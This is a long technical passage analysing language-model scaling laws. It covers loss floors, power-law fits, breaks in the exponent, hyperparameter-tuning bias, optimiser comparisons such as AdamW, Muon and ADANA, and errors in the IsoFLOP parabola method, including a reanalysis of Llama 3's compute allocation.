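The table compares the two published laws. One column uses Kaplan and colleagues' constants, which give a loss of about 26.4·C^(−0.05) with no floor, where C is in FLOP. The other column shows the frontier of the refitted Chinchilla formula.

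| Compute (FLOP) | Pure power law | Power law with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.32 | 3.49 |
| 10^19 | 2.96 | 2.93 |
| 10^20 | 2.64 | 2.55 |
| 10^21 | 2.35 | 2.31 |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10^23 | 1.87 | 2.03 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.96 |
| 10^25 | 1.48 | 1.91 |

From 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, the losses predicted by the two laws differ by less than 4 percent. This closeness is partly coincidence, because the two groups used different text and tokenized it differently, but the difference in the laws' shapes is not coincidental. The pure law drops below the refitted floor of 1.82 at about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and below Hoffmann and colleagues' original floor of 1.69 at about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than Gopher's training compute.

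Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the floor can easily make a fitted exponent less than half its true size. OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, using a power law with a floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* refits the points from OpenAI's plot, which spans about ten orders of magnitude of compute. A pure power law gave an exponent of 0.067 and an R² of 0.96, while adding a floor raised the exponent to 0.120 and R² to 0.9999. The range is wide enough that leaving out the floor noticeably lowers even R².

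Over a narrow range of compute, researchers may detect a loss floor without being able to measure it. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) fitted pure power laws to five budgets up to 10^20 FLOP and tested them at 3 × 10^20. The predicted losses were too low, as they would be if the true curve were bending towards a floor. The study kept the pure power laws because estimating the floor would have required more budgets, and it described its exponents as local to the fitted range.

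Ferbach and colleagues' 2026 paper surveys earlier work, in which pure power laws gave exponents of about 0.05 in nearly every study, even though the largest budgets ranged from about 10^20 to more than 4 × 10^23 FLOP. This agreement is compatible with a bend, because a line fitted over a wide range of compute gives an average slope. Between 10^18 FLOP and the 3 × 10^23 used for GPT-3, the refitted Chinchilla curve has an average slope of 0.044, while its local exponent falls from 0.085 to 0.016.

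### Why the pure power law looked so straight

Kaplan and colleagues' data covered eight orders of magnitude in compute, so a loss floor of 1.8 nats should have visibly bent their line. Pearce and Song explain that it did not because Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their compute count, which affected the slope of the loss as well as distorting the rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

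At the best model size, a slightly larger or smaller model has the same loss. A little more compute therefore lowers the loss by the same amount as if it all went into extra data, and the local exponent of the total loss is

β × (data penalty) / (total loss)

This holds whether or not compute includes embeddings, but the best model size and the data penalty depend on that choice. The next table applies Pearce and Song's formula with the refitted constants.

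| Non-embedding parameters | Local exponent, embeddings excluded | Local exponent, embeddings included |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.066 | 0.144 |
| 10^6 | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| 10^7 | 0.078 | 0.107 |
| 10^8 | 0.071 | 0.079 |
| 10^9 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| 10^10 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

When embeddings are counted, the floor makes the exponent fall steadily as models grow. Excluding embeddings lowers the exponent most for the smallest models, and this happens to offset the floor's effect. The exponent stays between 0.064 and 0.079 from 10^3 to 10^8 non-embedding parameters, a range of about six orders of magnitude in compute. Most of the bend appears above 10^8 parameters, near the top of Kaplan and colleagues' range.

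When Pearce and Song simulated training runs over that range and fitted a pure power law to the loss, they got an exponent of 0.069 with the refitted constants and 0.066 with the original ones. These agree only roughly with the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues found before correcting for batch size, but the simulation shows how a law with a floor could have produced an almost straight line. Pearce and Song suggest that this good fit may have led Kaplan and colleagues to choose the simpler formula.

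They recommend that future studies count all parameters and include a floor on the loss. Their example of unavoidable loss is the loss on the first token of a text. Because no text precedes that token, a model can at best learn how often each token comes first.

### Kaplan and colleagues' contradiction

Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data, but they noticed that two of their laws could not both hold at large scale. The loss falls as C^(−0.050) when compute C is used optimally, and as D^(−0.095) when the model is limited by the amount of data D.

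Under their rule for dividing compute, data grow only as C^0.26, so the second law implies that the data-limited loss falls as roughly C^(−0.025). A model's loss cannot go below this limit, yet the loss predicted by the first law falls twice as fast and must eventually cross it.

This crossing gives their estimated breakdown point of 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, where the loss would be 1.7 nats. They warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of ten, and using their rounded constants does shift it by about that much, to near 9 × 10^24 FLOP and 1.5 nats.

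Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured that at the crossing, a model would have extracted all the reliable information in its text, so the loss there would estimate the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted a floor of 1.69, close to the loss at the crossing, but this match is weak support for the conjecture. Loss per token depends on how the text is split into tokens, and the crossing depends on a rule for dividing compute that later work overturned. If data grow as C^0.5, the data-limited loss falls as C^(−0.048), almost as fast as under the compute law, and the contradiction nearly disappears. Kaplan and colleagues' first argument for a floor, that language is not fully predictable, is better.

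They even described the remedy that is now standard. Appending random tokens to every text would raise the loss by a constant, and the excess loss, which is the loss minus that noise floor, would be the more meaningful measure.

### Does the floor explain why exponents are small?

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) argue in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* that exponents of 0.05 to 0.10 make further scaling unsustainable. At an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 1,024 (2^10) times the resources. Critics had replied that such exponents are small only because the fits ignore the loss floor.

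Succi and colleagues accept that the floor matters but deny that it changes the conclusion. They model the loss as a floor plus a power law in model size N with exponent 1/3, scaled so that the loss is 1 at N = 1 and the floor is p. The floor makes up more than half of the loss once N exceeds ((1 − p)/p)³, which is about a million for p = 0.01 and 729 for p = 0.1. Beyond that size, the exponent of the total loss is below 1/6 and keeps falling as N grows. They conclude that the larger exponent, 1/3, is irrelevant to large models.

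The algebra is correct, and modern models are well past this crossover. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the size penalty equals the floor at about 9 million parameters. But the argument about compute depends on treating the floor as an error that scaling should remove. No amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, because most of it is floor. Halving the excess loss above the floor would take about 49 times the compute, which is a large increase but far less than 1,024 times.

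Succi and colleagues also cite a theory by Sharma and Kaplan that relates the exponent to the number of independent directions in the data. For 100 directions, the theory gives an exponent of 0.04. They describe this value as a lower bound, so the actual exponent may be larger.

The floor therefore explains most of the difference between 0.05 and 0.18. Whether an exponent of 0.18 is good enough depends on how useful a given reduction in excess loss is. Kaplan and colleagues thought even a small reduction might greatly improve quality.

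### The case for a second exponent

Ferbach and colleagues (2026) also report their own evidence that one exponent is not enough, even with a floor. They trained models of nine sizes, from 46 million to 2.6 billion parameters, on 20 tokens of web text per parameter. For AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimiser, a pure power law gave an exponent of 0.044, and adding a fitted floor of 0.99 nats raised it to 0.065.

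They then fitted a law with two power-law terms:

L = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f)

The exponents were about 0.115 for the fast term and 0.032 for the slow one, though the paper's table of results lists 0.125 and 0.034. Ferbach and colleagues interpret the two terms as an initial period of rapid improvement followed by slower gains, and suggest that the usual exponent of 0.05 averages over the two.

For one optimiser, this law has five adjustable constants, fitted to only nine losses. The joint fit covers five optimisers and requires them to share the floor a, which makes 21 constants for at most 45 losses. The additional losses add little information about the shape of the curve, because the optimisers' curves are nearly parallel and every run used the same random seed.

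The evidence also depends on how compute is counted. The table gives the AdamW fits, with each law extrapolated to 10^26 FLOP, about 100,000 times the compute of the largest run.

| Compute count | Floor | Exponents | R² | Loss at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings excluded | 0.99 | 0.065 | 0.9998 | 1.69 |
| Embeddings excluded | 0.11 | 0.125 and 0.034 | 0.9998 | 1.62 |
| Embeddings included | 1.04 | 0.074 | 0.9971 | 1.65 |
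| Embeddings included | 0.11 | 0.211 and 0.030 | 0.99996 | 1.72 |

When compute excludes embeddings, adding a second exponent does not improve the fit. Even for the smallest model, the slow term contributes more than half of the slope, so any early regime lies almost entirely below the measured range. When compute includes embeddings, the second term clearly improves the fit, and the two terms contribute equally to the slope at about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, well inside the measured range. This counts against Pearce and Song's account, in which a single power law with a floor should work best when compute includes embeddings.

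A small final exponent does not necessarily mean slow progress. With embeddings excluded, the two-term law has a final exponent of 0.034 instead of 0.065, yet it predicts a lower loss at 10^26 FLOP. Its exponent applies to all loss above 0.11 nats, whereas the 0.065 exponent applies only to loss above 0.99 nats.

### How far the floor fixes the result

Ferbach and colleagues tested how the floor affects the single-exponent law. When they capped the floor at 0.11 nats, the exponent was 0.048. With the loosest cap, the fitted floor was 1.05 nats and the exponent was 0.074.

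The fits may not have fully converged. When the floor was limited to at most 2 nats, the fitted value was 0.89. When the limit was raised to 95 percent of the lowest loss, or about 2.4 nats, the fitted value was 1.05. Both values are below both limits, so fits that had found the best floor would have given the same value each time.

They argue that the two-term law removes this ambiguity because the data then determine the floor. A floor of 0.11 nats would be remarkable, since it implies that an ideal predictor typically gives the correct next token of web text a probability of about 90 percent. But other floors fit about as well. The first row below is their fit for AdamW with embeddings included, and the other two are alternatives chosen to imitate it. C is in petaFLOP-hours (3.6 × 10^18 FLOP each).

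| Floor | Fast term | Slow term | Loss at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.106 | 0.405·C^(−0.211) | 2.68·C^(−0.030) | 1.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.234·C^(−0.25) | 1.957·C^(−0.055) | 1.77 |
| 1.5 | 0.0545·C^(−0.35) | 1.636·C^(−0.09) | 1.85 |

Both alternatives stay within about 0.003 nats of the original fit across the measured range. The random variation between Kaplan and colleagues' runs is about 0.02 nats, so nine losses cannot distinguish these curves. The slow exponent could be 0.03 or 0.09, depending on the floor.

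The two largest models influence the slow term most, and their learning rates came from a rule fitted to smaller models. If that rule was slightly off, the curve would flatten for a reason unrelated to any asymptotic exponent.

The experiment shows that the slope of the total loss falls with scale. It does not establish that the excess loss has two exponents, and it gives no reliable value for the second. Theory does not settle the question either. *Neural Scaling Universality* suggests that competing theories of the exponent may describe different training regimes, but it places the steeper law later in training.

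### Laws with breaks

Some researchers let the exponent change more freely. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) joins several power laws with smooth transitions, called breaks. With one break and slightly rearranged notation, the law is

L = a + b·x^(−p) · (1 + (x/x_b)^s)^((p−q)/s)

where x is the measure of scale. The exponent is p well below the break at x_b and q well above it, and s controls how sharp the change is. This law has six constants, and each further break adds three.

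A sum of two power laws is the special case of a broken power law in which s equals the gap between the exponents. With positive coefficients, the sum can only become flatter as scale increases. A broken power law can also become steeper, and its slope can change abruptly even when the two exponents are close.

This freedom makes a good fit less informative. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* states that, with enough segments, the formula can fit any smooth curve of one variable. The paper supports the formula by reporting that its extrapolations are quite accurate and that a few breaks are usually enough.

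In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extended the formula to several variables at once, including model size, dataset size, training steps and learning rate. They fitted it and several competing formulas to part of each dataset, then compared how well each formula predicted the rest. The unified law was the most accurate on eight of nine language tasks and 14 of 23 image-classification tasks.

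The unified law had a typical error of 0.4 percent on the loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, compared with 1.7 percent for the Chinchilla formula. At a loss of 2.3 nats, these errors are about 0.01 and 0.04 nats. For transformers trained at a constant learning rate, the errors were 0.8 and 7.2 percent. The Chinchilla formula therefore misses something that affects predictions. One simplified version of the unified law, with a floor, a separate penalty for each variable and an interaction term, had an error of 0.44 percent on Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, so most of the improvement there does not require the full law. This fits Videau and colleagues' finding that model size and data interact.

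The structure of a formula can matter more than the range of curves it can fit, and flexibility alone did not produce these gains. Caballero and colleagues prove that the simplest competing version can approximate any curve that the full unified law can. Yet on common-sense questions answered by recurrent networks, the simplest version's error was 27 percent, compared with 5 percent for the Chinchilla formula and 1 percent for the unified law.

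These results are weaker evidence about asymptotic exponents, because accurate predictions for held-out runs do not show that the last fitted segment continues indefinitely. Caballero and colleagues demonstrated extrapolation to scales ten times larger in several variables at once on a small artificial task, whereas the largest training runs can be thousands of times larger than the experiments used to plan them.

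### A break beyond the data

Any extrapolation may miss a break that lies beyond the largest run. Caballero and colleagues investigated this with a task in which a network sees 40 bits and must learn whether the number of 1s among four particular bits is odd or even. The network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, and then its error falls. The unified law predicted this fall from earlier data when each data point was averaged over more than 100 runs.

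A smooth break slightly bends the curve in advance, so it can be predictable before it is obvious. Caballero and colleagues then simulated noise-free data from the fitted law. Even then, accurate extrapolation past a break required data close enough to it.

Language-model experiments are much noisier. Suppose the excess loss follows a power law whose exponent changes from 0.18 to 0.08 at a fairly smooth break (s = 1). One decade before the break, the excess is only 1 percent above the original power law. If the excess is 0.49 nats, the difference is 0.005 nats, a quarter of the variation between Kaplan and colleagues' runs. Two decades before the break, the difference is ten times smaller. Three decades after the break, the excess is twice the original power law's value.

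*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) concludes that extrapolations from flexible formulas, including broken scaling laws, are inherently uncertain even when they perform well, and criticises methods that return only one best curve. A range of forecasts would represent that uncertainty better, but its width would still depend on how likely the researcher thought a break was before seeing one.

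## How much of the drift comes from poorly tuned small models?

Researchers choose a language model's hyperparameters, such as its learning rate and batch size, before training it. Poor choices raise the loss. If they raise it more in small models than in large ones, the fitted exponent starts too large and falls as the models grow, as it could with a finite-size effect. Poor tuning explains much of the drift in small language models, but it cannot explain all drift.

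### How uneven tuning tilts a scaling curve

Suppose the best achievable excess loss falls as C^(−η). Imperfect tuning multiplies it by 1 + s at the smallest compute budget and by 1 + t at the largest, and the fitting window covers w decades of compute. A line through the two ends then has the exponent

η + log10((1 + s)/(1 + t)) / w

If poor tuning raises the losses of small and large models by the same factor, the exponent is correct even though every loss is too high. The slope is too steep when the small models are worse tuned, and too shallow when the large models are, which can easily happen because tuning a large model takes so much compute.

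The table uses the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178. Poor tuning raises the excess loss by 10 percent for the smallest models and not at all for the largest.

| Width of window | Fitted exponent | Error in predicted excess loss, three decades past the window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 decade | 0.219 | 25% too low |
| 2 decades | 0.199 | 13% too low |
| 3 decades | 0.192 | 9% too low |

On the Chinchilla frontier, 10 percent of the excess loss at 10^18 FLOP is 0.17 nats. Poor tuning could realistically cause an error that large, since better settings lowered the loss in Porian and colleagues' low-budget runs by up to 0.5 nats.

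With more than two model sizes, the effect of an error also depends on which size has it. Lourie and colleagues work this out for an ordinary straight-line fit to four sizes, evenly spaced on a log scale. For a loss prediction one step beyond the largest size, a 1 percent error at the largest size moves the prediction by 1 percent. The same error at the smallest size moves it by half a percent in the opposite direction, and at the second-smallest size it has no effect. By the same formula, for a prediction ten steps beyond the largest size, a 1 percent error at the largest size moves the prediction by 3.7 percent, and one at the smallest size moves it by 3.2 percent in the opposite direction.

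### Scaling laws from models of 4 to 34 million parameters

Lourie and colleagues tested how much tuning small models need before a scaling law appears. Their main experiment used about 3,800 training configurations for transformers of seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, each about twice as large as the last. For each configuration, they randomly drew seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size and warmup length. They saved eight checkpoints during each run and finished training from each one, which gave losses for eight token budgets.

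The Chinchilla formula was fitted to the best losses from models with 4 to 34 million parameters. Models with 67 and 134 million parameters were used for validation, to guide choices about the method, and models with 268 million parameters were used for the final test.

With four configurations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the poorly tuned runs still added too much noise for a reliable fit. With 64, a law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and only 256 gave an accurate one. Searching too few configurations therefore scatters the points as well as tilting the curve, because the best of four random configurations depends partly on luck. With the full set of runs, the law's typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.004 bits per character, a measure of loss that does not depend on how the text is split into tokens.

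Other choices had less effect on whether a law appeared, though some made it much more accurate. Choosing the best hyperparameters separately for each combination of model size and token budget halved the squared error on the test models, and lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut that error by 98 percent. Forcing the size and data exponents to be equal made little difference.

Lourie and colleagues also counted parameters in six ways, with or without the embeddings, the output layer and attention compute, and obtained a reasonable law each time. Pearce and Song found that the choice of count strongly affects the parameter-count exponent ξ. The two findings are compatible because several definitions of size can each give a good fit to the loss and still imply different exponents.

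If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, searching 256 configurations at each of the four fitting sizes takes about a third as much compute as a single run with a billion parameters. That one run uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million parameters, or 65,536 with 4 million.

### Why small models are harder to tune

At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Four random tries would include at least one such configuration 28 percent of the time for the smaller model and 73 percent of the time for the larger one. Spending equal effort on every size can therefore leave the smaller models less well tuned.

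Lourie and colleagues also estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which is the number of independent directions in which changing the settings noticeably affects the loss near the optimum. They found that γ fell towards one as models grew. Ignoring random variation between runs, the expected gap between the best of M tries and the true optimum shrinks as M^(−2/γ). They calculate that 100 tries with two effective hyperparameters do as well as about 14 tries with one or 860 with three.

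But the rise from 7.9 to 28.1 percent probably overstates the tilt. The threshold is 0.1 bits at every size, while the excess loss shrinks with scale, so more configurations would pass even if poor settings always raised the excess loss by the same percentage. A constant percentage increase would leave the exponent unchanged.

Lourie and colleagues tried a model with constant percentages, and it predicted the losses of larger models fairly well. Letting the best settings shift with scale reduced its squared error on the test models by about a third, while letting the sensitivity change made the predictions slightly worse. None of their predictive models fit the full pattern, and their ranking depended on fitting details, but the results suggest that a shifting optimum may cause more of the tilt than a change in sensitivity does. Kaplan and colleagues made this kind of error by using a fixed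 warmup, which suited large models but harmed small ones.

### Why long extrapolations still fail

Even with good tuning, predictions far beyond the fitted model sizes were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues drew independent samples of 128 runs at each size from 4 to 34 million parameters and fitted a law to each sample. The laws agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes because the estimated loss floor varied widely between samples. At large enough sizes, differences in the floor account for nearly all of the difference between two laws.

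Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs, one with normalization layers before each block of computation and one with them after. These layers keep the signals inside a network at a steady scale. Placing them before gave lower losses over the tested sizes. When each design had its own loss floor, the fitted laws predicted that placing them after would eventually give lower losses, but when the two designs shared a floor, the prediction reversed. Lourie and colleagues favour placing them before, partly because that design was also easier to tune.

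More hyperparameter search at the same model sizes reduces the random error in each loss, but the loss floor becomes easy to estimate only once the curve begins to flatten, which requires larger models.

### Do better optimisers keep their advantage?

Comparing optimisers is a second way to test how tuning affects scaling. If one optimiser's advantage over another changes with model size, their loss curves have different slopes, and the difference may come from the optimisers or from their settings.

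AdamW adjusts each weight separately, while newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP treat each matrix of weights as a whole. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens. It measures an optimiser's speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number that optimiser used.

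"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" varied the hyperparameters one at a time for 12 combinations of model size and token budget, then used fitted formulas to set them for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. Matrix-based optimisers were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 130 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Weak baselines had inflated earlier claims of speedups over AdamW. Tuning only the learning rate in a widely used recipe doubled AdamW's speed on a 100-million-parameter model.

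Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that poor tuning of the larger models caused the decline. They derived rules for changing the learning rate with a network's width and depth. They also made weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and a related optimiser, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When these settings were scaled incorrectly, the advantage quickly disappeared.

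A small error is enough to cause such a decline. Qiu and colleagues point out that with a compute exponent of 0.05, a 2 percent change in loss is equivalent to about 40 percent of the compute. By the same arithmetic, a loss only 1.2 percent higher would account for the drop from 1.4 to 1.1. Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings at 1.2 billion parameters and found the loss within 0.003 nats of the best they could find, but they did this only for AdamW.

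Some of the tuning problem is itself a finite-size effect. The rules for the learning rate are exact only for very wide networks, and Qiu and colleagues found that for some optimisers the best learning rate was still shifting at realistic widths. Applying the optimiser to smaller blocks of each matrix, or limiting the size of each update, reduced this shift.

Batch size can also change how optimisers rank. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), two optimisers that average over more past gradients did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to that study's smaller batches, which make each gradient noisier and averaging more useful.

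### ADANA's growing advantage

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that its new optimiser, ADANA, has an advantage over AdamW that grows with scale. ADANA modifies AdamW to lengthen its memory of past gradients as training continues. Ferbach and colleagues compared the two optimisers in the same runs, on models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, and fitted two exponents to the results. The batches held about 65,000 tokens, and the direct search for learning rates stopped at 664 million parameters.

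At the largest sizes, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as ADANA to reach the same loss. The paper's 40 percent gain in efficiency therefore means that switching from AdamW to ADANA saves up to about 29 percent of the compute.

The result depends on the baseline and on a new setting, κ, which controls how strongly ADANA relies on its long memory. Gradually reducing weight decay during training was enough to improve AdamW by about 10 percent, and ADANA improved on this stronger baseline by a little over 30 percent. That gain grew with model size at κ = 0.85 but shrank at κ = 0.75, so the choice of κ determined whether ADANA seemed to scale better or worse.

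Uneven tuning can also exaggerate how much an optimizer's advantage grows with scale, because a fixed setting may suit large models better than small ones. In a test with batches eight times larger than in the main experiments, ADANA did badly on the smallest models and overtook Muon only on larger ones. Ferbach and colleagues suggest that the batch was too large for the small models, which trained for as few as 1,743 steps. This does not explain the main result, which came from the smaller batches.

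### A different exponent or a different constant?

Suppose two optimisers have the same loss floor, and their excess losses fall with compute C as C^(−η) and C^(−(η+δ)). The compute multiplier is the ratio of the slower optimiser's compute to the faster one's at the same loss. It grows as C^(δ/η), where C is the faster optimiser's compute. If the optimisers' excess losses differ only by a constant factor, δ is zero and the multiplier is the same at every scale.

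Tiny differences in exponent are enough to explain these results. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, Wen and colleagues' largest model uses about 85 times as much compute as their smallest. If their speed-up behaves like a compute multiplier, a decline from 1.4 to 1.1 over that range requires a δ of about −0.01, with η at 0.178. ADANA was ahead at every size, so its multiplier can have risen at most from 1.0 to 1.4 as compute grew about 19,000-fold, which requires a δ of no more than 0.006.

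Standard scaling-law fits cannot measure differences this small. The table gives the constants from two studies that fitted the Chinchilla formula separately to each optimiser, and the loss exponents these constants imply. One study is by Wen and colleagues. The other, *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026), trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter.

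| Study | Optimiser | Size exponent | Data exponent | Floor | Implied η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | AdamW | 0.156 | 0.280 | 1.73 | 0.100 |
| Wen and colleagues | Muon | 0.186 | 0.207 | 1.81 | 0.098 |
| Volkova and colleagues | AdamW | 0.49 | 0.38 | 2.11 | 0.214 |
| Volkova and colleagues | Muon | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.90 | 0.161 |

The floor should not depend on the optimiser, but Muon's fitted floor is 0.07 nats above AdamW's in one study and 0.21 nats below it in the other. Wen and colleagues used their fits to predict that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Their constants give a difference of about 0.002 nats, which is smaller than the typical error of either fit.

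Volkova and colleagues found that coefficients and exponents could change together with almost no effect on the fitted curve. They therefore recommend using AdamW's exponents and floor for every optimiser and fitting only two new constants, which multiply the effective numbers of parameters and tokens. This makes the fits more stable and improves extrapolation. But the method assumes that optimisers share their exponents, so it can't be used to test whether they do.

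*Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) compares optimizers as a given model is trained for longer. Muon reached AdamW's loss with 1.4 to 1.7 times fewer tokens over most of the range, and SOAP with 1.3 to 1.7 times fewer, which suggests a roughly constant advantage. ADANA started behind both but had a larger fitted exponent for tokens and caught up with Muon.

In solvable models, changing the optimiser can change the exponent. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* found steeper scaling in random-feature regression for optimisers that rescale the gradient, but left open whether this carries over to large language models. For language models, the evidence suggests that well-tuned matrix-based optimisers have an advantage that stays constant with scale. ADANA may have a slightly larger exponent, but to establish this, its advantage over an equally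 carefully tuned AdamW would have to keep growing at larger scales.

### Drift that tuning cannot remove

Poor tuning accounts for a large part of the drift in the parameter-count exponent. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the exponent falls from roughly 0.85 to 0.50, and changes to the warmup, learning-rate schedule and optimiser settings account for about 0.2 of that fall. For the loss exponent, Lourie and colleagues show that poor tuning can hide a scaling law completely, but they mainly measure prediction error, which does not give the size of the bias in the exponent.

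Researchers can separate tuning error from other drift by searching longer for good settings at the same model sizes, which reduces tuning error but leaves any true finite-size effect in place. Lourie and colleagues may have found such an effect. Even after extensive tuning, the formula fitted their shortest training runs poorly, and leaving out the two smallest token budgets noticeably improved the predictions. Those runs may have needed still better settings, or the formula may fail early in training.

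The accurate predictions at 268 million parameters do not rule out a slowly changing exponent either. They reach only eight times the size of the largest fitted model, and adjusting the uncertain floor could hide a gradual change over that range.

The clearest evidence of drift without poor tuning comes from the power-law random features model, whose exponents drift even in Paquette and colleagues' noise-free calculations. The asymptotic exponents in their theory describe the same training procedure, with the same rule for the learning rate, so poor tuning of the small models cannot explain the drift.

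## How can the fitting method hide or imitate a changing exponent?

How researchers choose and fit their runs can make a measured exponent change with scale even if the true exponent is constant, or can hide a real change. The parameter-count exponent ξ is especially prone to these errors.

In the Chinchilla formula, ξ equals β/(α+β) at every budget, so if the data follow the formula exactly, any drift in the measured ξ is an estimation error. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) shows that real drift requires a second power law in the size penalty or the data penalty. The rate of drift depends on how much more widely the exponents vary in one penalty than in the other. If they vary equally widely in both, the effects on ξ could cancel out, so a steady ξ does not prove that each penalty is a single power law.

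### The IsoFLOP parabola method

The most widely used of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods for estimating ξ has three steps:

1. Choose several compute budgets. At each budget, train models of different sizes, and give each model the number of tokens that uses up the budget, D = C/(6N).
2. For each budget, fit a parabola to the loss against log N, and take its lowest point as the best model size, N*.
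3. Fit a straight line to log N* against log C. Its slope is ξ.

The method is popular because it needs only simple fits and no estimate of the loss floor. But an IsoFLOP curve is not a parabola. If w = ln(N/N*), the Chinchilla formula at a fixed budget becomes

L = E + K·(e^(−αw)/α + e^(βw)/β)

where K is the common value of αA/N^α and βB/D^β at the optimum. A larger budget changes K and N* but leaves the shape of the curve alone. If researchers sample the same range of sizes around the optimum at every budget, the parabola misses N* by the same factor each time. That moves the line in step 3 up or down without changing its slope.

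Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, confirmed this with noise-free losses calculated from known formulas. They used five budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP, with 15 model sizes at each. The method recovered the exponent exactly whether or not α and β were equal, but it recovered the exact constant only when they were equal.

The error depends on the difference between α and β and on the range of sizes. Expanding the curve to third order shows that the estimate of ln N* is too high by about 0.11·(α − β)·h², where the 15 sizes run from N*/e^h to N*·e^h. With Hoffmann and colleagues' α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the predicted number of tokens is 0.3 percent too low when the sizes run from half to twice the best size, and 5.1 percent too low when they run from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size. If α is three times β, these errors grow to 1.7 and 23 percent.

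### When the sampled sizes drift off centre

Researchers do not know the best model size in advance, so they may centre their sampled sizes too high or too low. The fitted slope is still correct if the centre is off by the same factor at every compute budget, but it changes if that factor changes with compute. Czech and colleagues see signs of such a change in the published IsoFLOP curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

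In one of their simulations, the sampled token counts are centred on the optimum at 10^17 FLOP, but the centre drifts to three times the optimum at 10^21 FLOP. We can calculate how this drift affects ξ when the token counts at each budget range from half to twice the centre.

| α, β | True ξ | Measured ξ, first decade | Measured ξ, last decade | ξ from all five budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31, 0.31 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.496 |
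| 0.34, 0.28 | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.436 | 0.444 |
| 0.465, 0.155 | 0.250 | 0.245 | 0.214 | 0.229 |

The true exponent is constant in every row, but the measured exponent falls as compute grows, which a finite-size effect could also cause. When α and β are similar, the error is small, and far too small to explain the gap between Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73 and Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.50. It matters more when the exponents are very unequal. For the case in the last row, Czech and colleagues found that the predicted number of tokens at 10^24 FLOP was up to 35 percent too high.

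### The Llama 3 reanalysis

Meta used the parabola method to plan Llama 3. Czech and colleagues recovered the small runs from Meta's published plot, repeated the parabola fit, and got a token exponent of 0.5368, which matches Meta's 0.537. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula directly to the same runs. At 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the training budget of the largest Llama 3 model (405 billion parameters), the parabola method gave a recommended token count about 60 percent higher than the direct fit did.

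They calculated how much compute would have reached the same loss with the best division between parameters and tokens. This was less than the actual budget by 6.5 percent, or about $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. A 60 percent error in model size wastes so little compute because the loss is nearly flat around the best size. For small errors, the wasted fraction is about ½·(α+β)·(ln 1.6)², which is 6.6 percent if α + β is 0.6.

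The 60 percent is the difference between two extrapolations, since nobody has measured the true optimum at that scale. The simulated threefold drift wasted only 0.2 percent of the budget on a surface like Llama 3's, so drift of that kind cannot explain the difference. When Czech and colleagues removed badly off-centre runs and budgets whose curves were too flat, the two methods nearly agreed. This suggests that a few uninformative IsoFLOP curves caused most of the disagreement.

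### Fitting the whole surface

Czech and colleagues recommend fitting E, A, B, α and β to all the runs at once. This avoids the parabola, and the sampled sizes do not have to be centred on the optimum, but the fit is numerically difficult. In one of their examples, the curvature of the fitting error is about 3.5 × 10^11 times greater in its most curved direction than in its flattest, so an optimiser can easily stop before it has converged along the flat directions.

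Their solution, variable projection, relies on the formula being linear in E, A and B once α and β are fixed. For each candidate pair of exponents, ordinary least squares finds the other three constants exactly, so the optimiser searches only two dimensions. In the same example, this reduces the ratio of curvatures to about 11.

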